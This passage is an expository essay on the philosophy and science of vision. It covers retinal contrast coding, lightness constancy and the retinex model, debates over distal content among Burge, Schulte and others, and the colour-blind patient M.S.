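The retina also compares neighbouring places. The fibres of the optic nerve come from *ganglion cells*, and many of these have a receptive field with a small centre and a ring around it, called the surround. In an on-centre cell, light in the centre raises the firing rate and light in the surround lowers it. Off-centre cells do the reverse. Much of the surround's effect comes from horizontal cells, which pool the signals of many receptors and oppose the signal from the centre. Uniform light over the whole field has little effect, because centre and surround nearly cancel.

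Suppose six receptors lie in a row across the edge between a grey area and a white one, with luminances of 30, 30, 30, 90, 90 and 90. Each ganglion cell takes the luminance at its own position and subtracts the average of the luminances on either side. The two cells next to the edge give −30 and +30, and cells further away give zero. If the light becomes a hundred times stronger, the differences grow to −3,000 and +3,000, so subtraction alone doesn't remove the effect of the light. Dividing by the average luminance around the edge, as adaptation roughly does, gives −0.5 and +0.5 at both light levels.

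Many real ganglion cells respond weakly to uniform light, and a small group has its own light-sensitive pigment and signals the overall light level to the parts of the brain that control the pupil and the body clock. The human optic nerve, like the frog's, therefore includes some absolute coding.

### Images held still on the retina

If the eye mainly signals change, an image that never moves across the retina should disappear. Images normally do move across the retina, because the eyes drift and make tiny jumps called *microsaccades* even when a person stares at one point. In the early 1950s researchers found ways to cancel the effect of these movements, for example by using mirrors to shift the picture along with the eye. The Soviet psychologist Alfred Yarbus attached a small device to the eyeball with a suction cup.

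According to *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in*, a picture stabilised on the retina fades after a few seconds, and the colour or texture of the surrounding area takes its place. When experimenters project an image of the eye's own internal structure onto the retina, the image cannot slip at all, and it vanishes and never returns. This may be why people don't see the blood vessels in their own eyes. The fading probably doesn't depend on the retina alone, because single lines tend to vanish whole, meaningful figures last longer than meaningless ones, and a sudden noise can bring a picture back.

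*Subretinal electronic chips allow blind patients to read letters* reports that when implanted electrodes stimulated one fixed place on the retina, what the patients saw faded after about 15 seconds at 0.3 pulses per second, and after half a second at 10 pulses per second. Patients could see letters continuously when the implant was sensitive to light. This kind of implant moves with the eye, so each small eye movement shifts the image across it and stimulates new places on the retina.

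Not every stabilised image fades. In the experiments of *Finely tuned eye movements enhance visual acuity*, people looked straight at small, sharp, high-contrast figures, and none reported fading. Fading mostly affects faint, coarse patterns away from the centre of gaze. No method stops the image completely, so nobody knows whether a sharp figure would stay visible under perfect stabilisation. Microsaccades can bring a faded target back into view, as *Microsaccades restore the visibility of minute foveal targets* explains, but it is less clear how much they do to prevent fading in ordinary vision.

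When the surroundings replace a faded picture, light from the middle of the picture still reaches the retina, but the person no longer sees it. So what people see in the middle of an area, including its lightness, seems to depend partly on signals from its edges.

### Two papers, indoors and outdoors

A white paper reflects 90% of the light that falls on it, and a grey paper next to it reflects 30%. In a dim room, about 100 lux falls on both papers. Outdoors in daylight, 10,000 lux does. The amount of light each paper reflects is its reflectance multiplied by the light that falls on it.

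| | Indoors, 100 lux | Outdoors, 10,000 lux |
|---|---|---|
| Light from the white paper | 90 | 9,000 |
| Light from the grey paper | 30 | 3,000 |
| Ratio at the shared edge | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

The grey paper outdoors sends about 33 times as much light to the eye as the white paper indoors. Anyone who judged the papers by a signal of light level would take the grey one outdoors for much the lighter of the two. The ratio at the edge is the same in both places, because if surfaces with reflectances $R_1$ and $R_2$ receive the same light $E$, then

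$$\frac{L_1}{L_2} = \frac{R_1 E}{R_2 E} = \frac{R_1}{R_2}$$

On the traditional view Akins describes, a sense should pass on everything it receives, and a contrast signal doesn't, because it leaves out the light level. But leaving that out makes the signal a better guide to the papers, much as *E. coli* tracks a gradient better by ignoring the strength of the source. Akins could accept this and point out that the signal still doesn't determine how much light each paper reflects. A ratio of 3 to 1 fits papers that reflect 90% and 30% of the light, but also papers that reflect 30% and 10%.

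The cancelling also requires the same light to fall on both sides of the edge. Suppose the grey paper is removed and a shadow reduces the light on half of the white paper to a third of what it was. Indoors, the bright half reflects 90 units and the shaded half 30, as the two papers did. If the shadow is sharp, the ganglion cells along its edge respond as they did to the edge of the grey paper, because the light reaching them is the same.

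People mostly see a shadow on white paper as a shadow, so the brain must use more than the ratio at one edge. One cue is that shadows usually have blurred borders. Print on the page provides another, because the ratio of light from the ink to light from the paper is the same on both sides of a shadow's edge, which would be a strange coincidence if the paper itself had changed. Using these cues is decoding in Akins's sense, and it requires comparing signals from many cells.

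### Chaining the edges together

In 1971 Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, and John McCann proposed a way to derive the lightness of whole surfaces from the ratios of light at their edges. They called it *retinex*, a blend of "retina" and "cortex". In one of their demonstrations, uneven light fell on a patchwork of grey papers, so a dark paper near the lamp sent as much light to the eye as a pale one further away. People still saw the first as dark and the second as pale.

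Suppose three papers in a row reflect 90%, 30% and 60% of the light that falls on them. The light dims smoothly from left to right, measuring 240, 160 and 80 lux at the middles of the three papers. The 30% and 60% papers then reflect the same amount of light, 48 units, from their middles.

The model follows a path across the papers and compares each point with the next. Within a paper, neighbouring points differ very little, and the model treats any ratio close to 1 as exactly 1, which removes the slow fall in the light. At the border between the 90% and 30% papers, where the light is 200 lux, the luminance drops from 180 to 60. At the other border, where the light is 120 lux, it rises from 36 to 72. Multiplying the ratios that remain gives

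$$\frac{60}{180} \times \frac{72}{36} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The last paper should therefore be two-thirds as light as the first, which is correct, since 60% is two-thirds of 90%. The middle paper comes out one-third as light as the first, which is also correct, although its centre sends out the same light as the centre of the paper to its right.

To turn these proportions into shades, the model takes the highest value on each path as white and averages the results of many paths. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, describe a similar rule in the psychologist Alan Gilchrist's theory of lightness, in which the highest luminance counts as white. Without such a rule, they point out, relative luminance gives relative lightness at best, but people see particular shades. The luminance of a single patch doesn't determine the shade people see either, because in the right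 surroundings a patch of any luminance can look like any shade from black to white.

The model gives wrong results wherever its assumptions fail. It keeps the ratio at the edge of a sharp shadow, so it classifies the shaded half of a white page as grey. It classifies a paper whose pigment fades gradually from white to grey as uniform. If nothing white is in view, it classifies the lightest thing as white. People make a similar mistake in a demonstration by the psychologist Adhémar Gelb, in which a black disc in a hidden spotlight looks white. If someone holds white paper beside it in the same light, the disc suddenly looks black or dark grey.

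### Two illusions of lightness

In the Cornsweet illusion, two areas have the same luminance, say 50 units, except near their shared border. Towards the border, the left area brightens gradually to 60 and the right area darkens gradually to 40, so luminance drops sharply where they meet. Most people see the whole left area as lighter than the whole right area. If they cover the border with a pencil, the two areas look alike.

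Retinex predicts an illusion here because it discards the gradual slopes and keeps the sharp ratio of 40 to 60. Its answer would be correct in some scenes. A 60% paper to the left of a 40% paper would send the same pattern of light to the eye if the light were 100 lux at the border, falling to about 83 on the left and rising to 125 on the right. In the usual printed version, the light is even and the two areas reflect the same amount, so the experience is false if it is about the surfaces, though it comes from a method that gets papers right under uneven light.

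Simultaneous contrast is harder for the model to explain. When two identical grey squares lie on black and white backgrounds, the square on black looks somewhat lighter. Local contrast explains the direction of the effect, since the square on black is lighter than its background and the square on white is darker, but it predicts far too large an effect. If the black background reflects 5% of the light, the squares 30% and the white background 90%, the square on black reflects six times as much light as its background and the square on white a third as much, yet the squares look only slightly different.

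The full retinex chain has the opposite fault and predicts no illusion at all. A path from one square to the other crosses three borders, and the ratios cancel:

$$\frac{5}{30} \times \frac{90}{5} \times \frac{30}{90} = 1$$

Human vision seems to lie between the two. It can relate surfaces that don't touch, as the chain does, but it gives extra weight to the nearest edge.

The ganglion cells are working normally when the squares, which are the same shade, look different. Their responses follow the contrast at each square's border, and those contrasts do differ. The mistake occurs only in a state that is about the squares themselves.

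### Burge's line between registration and perception

Tyler Burge thinks this is a difference between two kinds of state (*Reply to Block*, 2014). On his view, the earliest states in a perceptual system only *register* information. Features of the environment cause them, and their function is to correlate with those features, but they aren't by nature accurate or inaccurate, whereas perceptual states are. Perceptual states also always belong to constancies.

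Constancies matter to Burge because, as the shadow shows, many different scenes can produce the same light at the retina. According to a review of *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge thinks the defining task of perception is to overcome this *underdetermination*. The visual system does so through automatic processes that favour some possible causes over others. For example, a process might favour a change of surface over a change of light wherever an edge is sharp. Burge calls the laws of these processes formation principles. The visual system follows these laws without representing them, just as the solar system follows Kepler's laws without representing them.

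When such a process works, the person's state stays the same because the surface does, despite changes at the eye. In an unusual scene, the same process produces an error. Burge holds that constancies are certainly sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary.

The ganglion cells' contrast signal is hard to place in this division. It looks like a constancy because it stays the same while the light changes a hundredfold, but it follows a ratio of light at the retina, which is as proximal as the light level. Burge could say that the signal only registers the ratio, since nothing in the cell ties the signal to papers rather than shadows.

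Burge also rejects the teleosemantic idea that accuracy comes from biological function. A predator detector that goes off too often might improve an animal's fitness, if all the running made the animal stronger and more agile. The detector would then be useful but frequently wrong. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), Burge says the job of perceptual states is "to get something right, not to get something done".

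### Do constancies mark the line?

Ganson and colleagues agree with Burge that we should look to psychology to find out what sensory states are, but they don't think psychologists draw the line where Burge does. One of their examples is how the brain uses small differences between the two eyes' images to estimate how far away something is. The mechanisms that do this are not constancy mechanisms.

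Burge's book answers that there is such a thing as distance constancy. A red circle, a blue square and a rough black body in motion can all look equally far away, although they stimulate the eye very differently. Ganson and colleagues reply that psychologists don't use the term this way. Lightness constancy is a real achievement because luminance mixes the effects of the surface and the light, and the visual system has to separate them. Nothing in the stimulus for distance plays the part of luminance. If any stability counted as constancy, the term would also cover a burning pain that feels the same when the stimulus gets slightly stronger, and Burge doesn't count pain as perception.

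The eyes also turn inward to look at something close, and the angle gives its distance. If the eyes are 6.3 cm apart and each turns inward by 3.6°, their lines of sight cross about 50 cm away. Burge treats this as a clear case of perception, even though the distance follows from the angles by geometry and no formation principle has to supply missing information. Burge replies in his book that the angles don't determine whether there is any object at that point. That is true, but they still determine how far away the point is.

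Ganson and colleagues also argue that a state's content may explain nothing about behaviour even where there is constancy. They draw on Dretske's worry about hard-wired behaviour, discussed earlier in connection with *E. coli*. A rat that has learned that white walls in a maze lead to treats would stop going to those walls if the treats stopped, but an animal with an inborn attraction to white things would keep going to them, however good its lightness constancy.

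Ganson's own reply to that worry weakens this objection. The reply is that information can explain why a fixed response succeeds. For example, an inborn attraction to white things would lead an animal to them in both sun and shade only if the signal behind it varied with the surface and not with the amount of light.

The philosopher Lauren Olin argues that Burge fails to secure a distinction between perception and "mere" sensation. Burge relies on a tradition that holds the stimulus at the eye is too poor to determine what is out there. Olin notes that much of the research behind that tradition used simple displays, and that real scenes offer further cues, such as shading, texture and outlines. Some constancies may also depend on relations already present in the stimulation. Foster and Nascimento showed in 1994 that ratios of responses in the retina's cones could in principle support constancy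 for relations between colours. A system that responds to the right ratio might have constancy without constructing a representation. The example of the two papers fits Olin's point well, but the sharp shadow doesn't, because there the ratio is the same even though the surfaces are different.

Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, accept that constancy mechanisms track distant things, but don't see why distance should matter. Shivering has the function of indicating a drop in the body's core temperature. It can happen without a drop, so it too can misindicate, yet Burge wouldn't call it inaccurate. Burge says constancies separate appearance from reality, but the pattern on the retina is as real as the sheet of paper being seen.

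In their view, a system is itself subject to a standard of accuracy only if it can change its behaviour when it gets something wrong. Gelb's disc suggests that lightness vision can't do this. The disc looks white again as soon as the white paper is gone, even to someone who has just found out that it is black. Burge would probably say that the requirement is too strict. *Origins of Objectivity* criticises several philosophers for tying perception to abilities that infants and most animals lack.

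### Why the surface and not the retinal pattern?

Even if Burge is right that seeing white paper is a state that can be accurate or inaccurate, something still has to make that state about the paper. Hill (2022), in *Perceptual Experience*, gives the example of seeing an apple tree. Given the experience, it is likely both that there is a tree in front of the viewer and that there are images of it on the viewer's retinas. If aboutness were only a matter of carrying information, the experience would be about both the tree and the images, but the viewer sees the tree, not the images. Philosophers call this the *distality problem*.

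Burge's solution, in the interview, starts from the fact that animals ate, mated and found their way around before any of them could represent anything. Biologists explain those activities in terms of things in the environment, not patterns of stimulation. That tends to rule out retinal patterns as a category of content, but it doesn't pick out a particular content. Burge therefore adds that the animal must be able to discriminate whatever it represents, through capacities such as constancies.

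Teleosemantic theories need a different solution, because a visual system's biological function seems to include responding to the retinal pattern. The system responds to surfaces *by* responding to light on the retina, and if it evolved to do one by means of the other, it evolved to do both. On Neander's theory, which the toad illustrated, perception represents the more distant cause. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, argues that this theory still can't account for distal content and proposes a new version of the theory.

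To show what is wrong with Neander's rule, Schulte imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that hunt the red ones because they need potassium. The potassium is a more distant cause than the red surface, so under the rule the toad's perceptual state would represent potassium. But Neander wanted perceptual states to represent visible features of surfaces, not hidden ones.

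Schulte's solution appeals to constancy mechanisms. Thanks to the toad's size constancy, the same cells fire whether a prey object 1 cm high covers 2° of the visual field or 32°. The object is present whenever the cells fire normally, but no single retinal pattern is. The system's function is therefore to respond to the object. Similarly, white paper looks white whether it sends 90 or 9,000 units of light to the eye, and the white surface is common to both cases.

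Schulte requires the content to be the *most natural* of the normal causes, meaning the one that is least like a list. Without this requirement, one could still say that the state represents a long list of retinal patterns joined by "or". If two causes are equally natural, as redness and potassium may be, the state represents the more immediate one.

### Garson's objections

Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, thinks this is broadly the right kind of solution, but that Dretske had a better version in 1986. Dretske required only that different stimuli produce the same state. A kangaroo rat might detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and since either can produce the state without the other, the state is about the snake rather than the image or the noise. Constancy mechanisms are one way for many stimuli to produce one state. Garson objects that Schulte uses the same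 argument as Dretske to support a narrower requirement, without giving a reason for narrowing it.

Garson also finds the naturalness condition ad hoc. Dretske's appeal to learning, discussed earlier with the toad, already excludes lists of stimuli for some animals. If the rat can learn to recognise snakes by smell, and later by some other sign, no fixed list covers everything that could produce the state. Garson doesn't think the choice between redness and potassium belongs to the distality problem either. Both are properties of the insect, so anyone choosing between them already agrees that the state is about the insect and not the retina.

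In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) replies that these criticisms fail, and then discusses Dretske's alternative. Garson had anticipated a possible defence that the theory is meant only for sensory perception and so needn't cover a state that sight, sound and smell can all produce. Garson prefers the more general theory, other things being equal.

Lightness gives some support to the narrower theory. A rat may learn to detect a snake by its smell, but nobody learns to see paper as white by its smell. If we can't easily learn to see lightness through new kinds of sign, Dretske's appeal to learning doesn't rule out a list of retinal patterns as what lightness vision represents, and something like naturalness has to rule it out instead.

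### A retinal pattern that is just as constant

Balthazar argues in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* that naturalness can't do it either, because the light reaching the eye already has a stable pattern that isn't a list. If one surface reflects all the light and another reflects half, they send 6 and 3 units to the eye under a light of 6 units, and 3 and 1.5 units under a light of 3. The first surface sends twice as much light as the second both times, so a visual system that treats the highest luminance as white will produce the same two experiences.

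On both occasions, the light from the white surface has the highest luminance in the scene, although the amount of light differs. This relation is proximal because it holds in the light at the eye, and it is present every time this system correctly sees something as white. It is also present during errors. If 3 units of light fall on the white surface and 9 on the grey one, they reflect 3 and 4.5 units, and the system sees the grey surface as white. The experience therefore follows the proximal relation more closely than it follows the surface.

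The same goes for the two papers. The 3 to 1 ratio helps the brain respond to them because it stays the same when the light changes, but it is a ratio between two patches of light on the retina. Balthazar thinks more realistic models of constancy will have the same problem, since they also extract some feature of the stimulation that stands in for the surface.

Schulte could answer that a relation between patches of light is less natural than a property that a surface has by itself. Balthazar replies with an account of how surfaces get their colours. Light enters a thin layer of the material, where an electron can absorb a photon only if the photon's energy matches the gap between the electron's energy level and a vacant higher one. A simplified material with gaps of 2.2 and 3.0 electron volts absorbs light of those energies, and the rest comes back out. Absorption depends on the relation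 between two levels, not on the electron's energy by itself, so the cause in the surface is relational as well.

It doesn't clearly help either to say that the state represents reflectance, the surface's disposition to reflect certain proportions of light. Two surfaces can share a reflectance for different reasons, such as the energy levels of their electrons or tiny structures that make light waves interfere. Some philosophers think that a property with such varied causes is little better than a list of them, but others disagree. Balthazar concludes only that nobody has shown the surface property to be more natural than the property at the eye.

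A remark in Burge's reply to Block suggests a way to resist this. The shapes by which people recognise faces have little in common geometrically, but Burge thinks they form an objective group because they matter systematically to face recognition. The North Sea is objective in the same way, since it matters to shipping, even though it plays no role in physics. By that standard, reflectance could be natural enough for a theory of vision, whatever its chemistry. But the relation at the eye also matters systematically to vision, so the standard doesn't favour the surface over that relation.

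It may be better to ask what the animal does with the state. Suppose an animal eats white berries and its visual system works as Balthazar describes. When a grey berry in bright light has the highest luminance, the relation at the eye is present, but the animal goes to the wrong berry. The whiteness of the berries explains why going to what looks white usually gets the animal a meal, and the relation at the eye explains this only to the extent that it correlates with whiteness. This argument is like the one that favoured the gradient over the receptors in *E. coli*, and it fits Millikan's theory better than Neander's or Schulte's. It also brings back the difficulty about the toad, because the animal needs the berry to be edible, and whiteness is useful only as a sign of that.

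## Colour contrast without seen colours

Two surfaces can send equal amounts of light to the eye but differ in the wavelengths of that light, as a red card and a green card of matching brightness do. Most people see this *spectral contrast* as a difference in colour. A man known in the scientific literature as M.S. can use it to see shapes and movement, although he says that the world looks grey. His case gives us reason to doubt that the signals this contrast produces are about colours.

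### The tests of M.S.

M.S. became ill in 1970, when he was 22, probably with a viral infection of the brain. It left him with *cerebral achromatopsia*, a loss of colour vision caused by damage to the brain, not the eyes. He also lost the left half of his visual field and has trouble recognising faces and objects. But he can still see fine detail, and all three types of colour receptor in his eyes work.

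In a standard hue-sorting test, people arrange coloured chips of equal luminance in order, and a higher score means more errors. Chadwick, Heywood and colleagues, in *Translucence perception is not dependent on cortical areas critical for processing colour*, report that M.S. scored 1245 in an early test and 1268 when he was 67. A healthy person of that age would score about 170 to 195, and someone placing the chips at random would score about 1200.

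In *On the role of parvocellular (P) and magnocellular (M) pathways*, Heywood, Cowey and Newcombe (1994) hid coloured squares and shapes in checkerboards whose squares varied in luminance. Akins (2001) describes the displays in detail in *More Than Mere Coloring*. When the grey squares were all similar, M.S. could not find a pale red square among them, but he could find a highly saturated one. When the greys ranged widely from dark to light, he could not find the saturated square either.

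The researchers then arranged coloured squares into larger shapes. Against a high-contrast background of the same kind, M.S. could trace a pale green cross with his finger. He could also pick out the individual squares that formed a shape, although he could not see squares of the same size and paleness on their own.

M.S. also saw motion from colour differences alone. Horizontal red and green stripes, matched for luminance, jumped up or down by a quarter of a cycle, and he gave the direction without a mistake. Suppose each stripe is 2 cm wide, so each jump is 1 cm. If M.S. could detect only that there was an edge, he could not tell up from down, because each edge would land midway between the old positions of two edges. To get the direction right, his visual system must distinguish edges with red above from edges with green above. Edges of one kind are 4 cm apart, so the pattern could have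 moved 1 cm one way or 3 cm the other, and the shorter jump is the better match. Heywood and colleagues concluded that M.S. has access to the *sign* of colours that he does not perceive.

### Why shades of grey do not explain it

The obvious explanation is that M.S. sees colours as shades of grey. This fits the results for single squares well. If a saturated red looks almost black to him, it will stand out among medium greys and disappear among squares that range from black to white.

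Akins points out that the idea that M.S. sees colours as greys doesn't fit the result with the cross. If the pale green squares looked like some shade of grey, they should have blended into the varied greys of the background. One could reply that many squares of the same grey might form a visible patch even where one square would not. But the moving stripes are harder to explain this way. If red and green looked like different greys to M.S., he could tell a red patch from a green patch of the same luminance, and he can't. If they looked like the same grey, the stripes would have formed a uniform field and he couldn't have seen them move, but he did.

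Chadwick and colleagues provide further evidence that M.S. does not simply see what other people see in a black-and-white photograph. They showed him photographs of glasses of tea and asked him to rank them by strength or by milkiness. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is random, he averaged 0.26 for milkiness. For strength he averaged −0.53, so he tended to put the glasses in reverse order. People with normal vision who saw greyscale versions averaged at least 0.77 on both tasks. M.S. has also lost other abilities, including telling textures apart, so colour blindness alone may not explain his poor rankings.

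### Cone-opponent signals

The eye's colour receptors, the *cones*, come in three types, called S, M and L because they respond best to short, medium and long wavelengths. Each type responds to a broad range of wavelengths, so a cone can respond the same way to a dim light at its best wavelength and a brighter light at another. To separate wavelength from intensity, the visual system has to compare the outputs of different cone types. A signal that depends on the difference between these outputs is *cone-opponent*.

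Here is an example with invented numbers for three lights.

| | L cones | M cones | L − M | (L − M) / (L + M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | 60 | 80 | −20 | −0.14 |
| Red light | 60 | 20 | +40 | +0.50 |
| Red light, twice as strong | 120 | 40 | +80 | +0.50 |

The L cones respond equally to the green light and the weaker red light, but L minus M is negative for the green light and positive for the red. Doubling the intensity of the red light doubles this difference. Dividing the difference by the total, as in the last column, removes the effect of intensity.

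Even then, the wavelength cannot be worked out from the signal. If the green light and the weaker red light shine together, the L cones give 120 and the M cones 100. A single yellow light could produce the same pair of responses.

The signals that leave the eye are even more ambiguous, because many ganglion cells compare places as well as wavelengths. One such cell might add the L response from the centre of its receptive field and subtract the M response from the surround. The weaker red light over the whole field then gives 60 − 20, or +40. A small white spot surrounded by darkness also gives +40 if it produces an L response of 40 in the centre. Byrne and Hilbert, in *The Science of Colour and Colour Vision*, explain that no purely chromatic channel leaves the retina. The brain can separate wavelength from intensity and position only by comparing signals from several kinds of cell, which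 is decoding in the sense Akins discussed in 1996.

### What Akins thinks colour vision is for

In the 2001 chapter, Akins suggests that we ask what an animal could do with information about wavelength, rather than why it is useful to see colours. Many uses have little to do with seeing colours. The skipjack tuna hunts from below and has a single visual pigment that matches the light from above, so its prey appears as a dark shape on a bright background. The water flea *Daphnia* swims actively in blue light and slows down in red light, perhaps because water rich in the plankton it eats absorbs blue.

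An animal with several types of cone can use spectral contrast to resolve ambiguities in luminance. Dark patches moving across a scene might be the spots of a leopard walking through grass or the shadows of leaves in the wind. Spectral contrast can distinguish them because it moves with the leopard but not with the shadows. Laboratory work described by Akins also shows people using spectral contrast in this way. In 1991 Papathomas and colleagues gave people displays in which colour and luminance moved in opposite directions. As they reduced the luminance contrast, each person reached a point at which colour determined the direction they saw. In other experiments, people who could not see depth in a pair of dot patterns from luminance alone could see it once the patterns also differed in colour.

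Akins concludes that colour vision chiefly encodes spectral contrast, which the brain uses to find objects and work out their shape, depth and motion. Seeing surfaces as coloured is another use of the same information. In *More than Mere Colouring*, Akins and Hahn (2014) extend the argument to the third type of cone that we have in addition to the other two. They think it brought many advantages, only one of which is seeing surfaces as having colours such as red or green.

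The theory also gives a different account of why the eye adapts to coloured light. Akins thinks adaptation matters more for helping us find a yellow banana among green ones than for keeping it looking yellow from noon to dusk, which is the usual explanation. The two aims can conflict, as in a room with red velvet curtains and red wallpaper. If the eye adapts to the red they share, a slight difference between them becomes easier to see, but both look less red than they are.

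On this theory, M.S. has lost some of the processes that use spectral contrast and kept others, rather than being left with the remains of a damaged "colour centre". Akins asks us to imagine a colour-blind people who assume that, because they see things as light or dark, the brain must have a brightness centre that supplies greys to the systems for motion and depth. We would find such a centre implausible, and Akins thinks a colour centre is no more plausible.

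This also suggests what M.S.'s experience might be like. Akins thinks ordinary colour experience may consist of several strands, and that M.S. may have lost some of them and kept others, which he doesn't recognise as colour. Mandik (2014) goes further in *What Is Visual and Phenomenal but Concerns Neither Hue Nor Shade?*, arguing that someone could see that a mat is rectangular without seeing it as differing from the floor in hue or shade, just as one can think that it is rectangular without thinking about its colour. Something similar may happen in normal vision. Papineau argues in *Can We Really See a Million Colours?* that people have only a limited range of colour responses to single surfaces, plus a separate ability to register that two neighbouring surfaces differ.

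### Later tests of M.S. and other patients

Later experiments support the idea that the brain can process colour edges without producing colours. Cowey, Alexander and colleagues (2008), in *Pupillary responses to coloured and contourless displays in total cerebral achromatopsia*, measured the pupils of two patients who could not tell any colours apart. The patients' pupils responded to coloured displays with sharp borders but not to ones that faded gradually into the background, whereas the pupils of people with normal vision responded to both. The patients often could not see the borderless displays at all, even though the colour contrast was strong.

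The surviving process is also quite limited. Kentridge, Heywood and Cowey (2004), in *Chromatic edges, surfaces and constancies in cerebral achromatopsia*, found that M.S. could tell borders apart by the colours on either side, even when the luminance was the same. In simple displays, he and people with normal vision both relied on the contrast between a patch and its immediate background. In more complex displays, people with normal vision also related distant surfaces to one another, roughly as Land's retinex model does, but M.S. still relied on local contrast. Kentridge and colleagues think that this loss is closely related to his loss of colour experience. If so, seeing colours depends on linking edges together, which M.S. does not do even though he can detect them.

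In the same study, M.S. could no longer distinguish the borders when a sharp change in luminance masked them. That makes the green cross more puzzling, because its outline ran between squares of different luminance. Perhaps a large shape gives his visual system enough edges to combine.

Another patient has roughly the opposite problem. In *Color contrast processing in human striate cortex*, Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz tested a man missing his right striate cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive most signals from the eye. He judged colours by wavelength and did not use contrast with the background. People therefore seem able to lose the use of contrast while keeping colour experience, as well as the reverse.

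Heywood and Kentridge (2003), in *Achromatopsia, color vision and cortex*, raise a problem for the theory of a single colour centre. If early visual areas can produce experiences of hue in patients who respond only to wavelength, it is hard to see why they don't in people with achromatopsia, whose early areas are intact. Brain imaging in people and recordings from monkeys suggest that there are several colour areas with different functions. This fits Akins's view better than a single centre would, but Akins also has to explain why M.S. lost all experience of hue when so much of his colour processing survived.

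### What is an edge signal about?

M.S.'s case shows, as the earlier cases could not, that a signal can depend on spectral contrast and help someone see an object without standing for any colour the person sees. When M.S. traces the cross, the signal from its border is useful because there is a cross there, and whether the cross is green makes no difference to the tracing.

The signal could still represent something. In *The Paradox of Colour Constancy*, Davies argues that M.S. consciously represents a property of edges. The content would be something like "redder by this much on the disc's side", without specifying the colour of the disc or its background. Similarly, a sign that reads "step down 20 cm" gives the difference in height between two floors but not the height of either. Davies thinks this content affects how borders look to M.S., even when the surfaces on either side look the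 same.

Davies's main evidence comes from a 1998 experiment by Hurlbert and colleagues. M.S. saw two coloured patches, each on its own background, and had to say whether they were the same. In some pairs, the cones' responses to patch and background had shifted together, much as they would if only the light had changed. In others, the contrast at the patch's edge was different. When the L- and M-cone contrasts differed, M.S. was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and luminance could not have helped him. He failed when only the S-cone contrast differed. He also failed on L- and M-cone contrasts when the backgrounds were patchworks of many colours.

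Natural changes of light leave such contrasts almost unchanged, for the reason given earlier for lightness, so Davies credits M.S. with a basic kind of colour constancy. This constancy applies to edges rather than surfaces. If someone moves a red berry from green leaves to brown soil, the contrast at its edge changes even if the light stays the same. A signal that follows the edge is therefore a poor guide to the berry's colour, although it is a good guide to where the berry ends.

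It is less clear how much edge signals contribute to constancy in normal vision. In one study Davies describes, people judged whether the light or the surfaces had changed, and thick black borders between the patches made their judgements only moderately less accurate. In another, constancy fell quickly as the border widened to one degree of visual angle. But such a border both hides the colour edge and reduces the background's influence on how the patch looks, so neither result isolates the effect of the edge signals Davies has in mind.

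Edge signals can also be wrong. If a projector casts a sharp green cross of light onto a white wall, M.S. might trace it just as he traced the one in the checkerboard. His edge signal would be accurate if it represented only where the colour of the light changes, but false if it represented the end of a surface, since the wall continues. The second reading has the advantage of explaining why detecting colour edges is useful, at least for an animal that needs to find fruit or avoid leopards.

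### Has Akins changed position?

The 2001 chapter uses the same method as the 1996 work. Both examine what a sense does before considering what it represents, and both reject the assumption that a signal must correspond to a property in the world. The cell that responds equally to red light and a white spot would fail the traditional view's requirement of constant correlation as clearly as a cold receptor does.

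But Akins's emphasis also changes. Her 1996 examples showed senses tailored to an animal's particular needs. In 2001 she says that this specific encoding suits animals with simple behaviour, such as frogs. Primates thread needles, pick fruit and recognise faces, so their eyes need to retain as much information about the image as possible. This is surprisingly close to the traditional view's demand for a neutral record, except that the record is of contrasts in an image, not the properties of things.

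The two positions are consistent if the 1996 argument is that senses need not give the brain a neutral picture of the world. They are much harder to reconcile if the argument is that senses represent nothing, because on the later theory vision uses contrast signals to discern the position, shape and motion of objects. Mandik also takes Akins's later work to allow that vision, helped by knowledge about the scene, reveals objective properties of surfaces, such as how much light they reflect.

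*Colour constancy for an unseen surface* (Norman, Akins and colleagues, 2014), which Akins co-wrote, fits this milder reading. As described earlier, hidden patches affected people's responses according to surface colour, not reflected light. The result is slightly awkward for one suggestion in the 2001 chapter, that the visual system may work out the colours of surfaces only when it needs them, because here it seems to have worked out the colours of surfaces that people never knew they had seen.

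### Do colour experiences represent reflectance?

Byrne and Hilbert defend a more traditional answer, that colour experiences represent the *spectral reflectance* of surfaces, which is the proportion of light a surface reflects at each wavelength. Reflectance doesn't change with the lighting. Mizrahi (2022) quotes their argument in *Color Constancy Illuminated*. They argue that colour must be a property of objects because objects are what look coloured. Tomatoes don't seem to change colour when carried from a sunny garden into a lamplit kitchen. So if our colour perceptions are often accurate, colour must be a property that stays the same in both places, as reflectance does.

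M.S. apparently has no colour experiences, so he is not a counterexample to the theory, which is about what such experiences represent. Someone could agree with Akins that spectral contrast mostly serves other purposes, and with Byrne and Hilbert that when a tomato looks red, the experience is about its reflectance. The disagreement is over how often the visual system works out anything like a reflectance. Akins doubts that it does so for every object in view, because the calculation is so hard, and suggests that it may often assign only a rough category such as "very bright red".

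Chirimuuta questions whether vision science supports the reflectance theory in *Reflectance realism and colour constancy* (2008). Hilbert wrote in 1987 that there would be little point in identifying colour with a property the visual system could not detect. He relied on a proof by Laurence Maloney and Brian Wandell that three types of cone are enough to recover reflectances if two numbers can describe each reflectance.

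Counting readings and unknowns shows why the limit is two numbers per reflectance. Suppose a scene contains three surfaces under one light, and describing the light takes three numbers. Three types of cone give three readings for each surface, or nine in all. If each reflectance takes two numbers, there are six unknowns for the surfaces and three for the light, which also makes nine. If each takes three, there are twelve unknowns, so many combinations of surfaces and light fit the nine readings equally well.

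Real reflectances are more complicated than that. Chirimuuta cites studies in which researchers needed more than five numbers per reflectance to reproduce images that people couldn't tell from the originals. But the theory only needs vision to recover reflectances approximately, and real scenes contain other clues about the lighting, such as shadows and highlights. Chirimuuta's deeper objection is that scientists who treat vision as working back from light to surfaces interpret the data differently from those who don't. If so, the data can't be neutral evidence for a philosophical theory that starts from the same idea. This weakens the scientific case for the reflectance theory but doesn't show that the theory is false.

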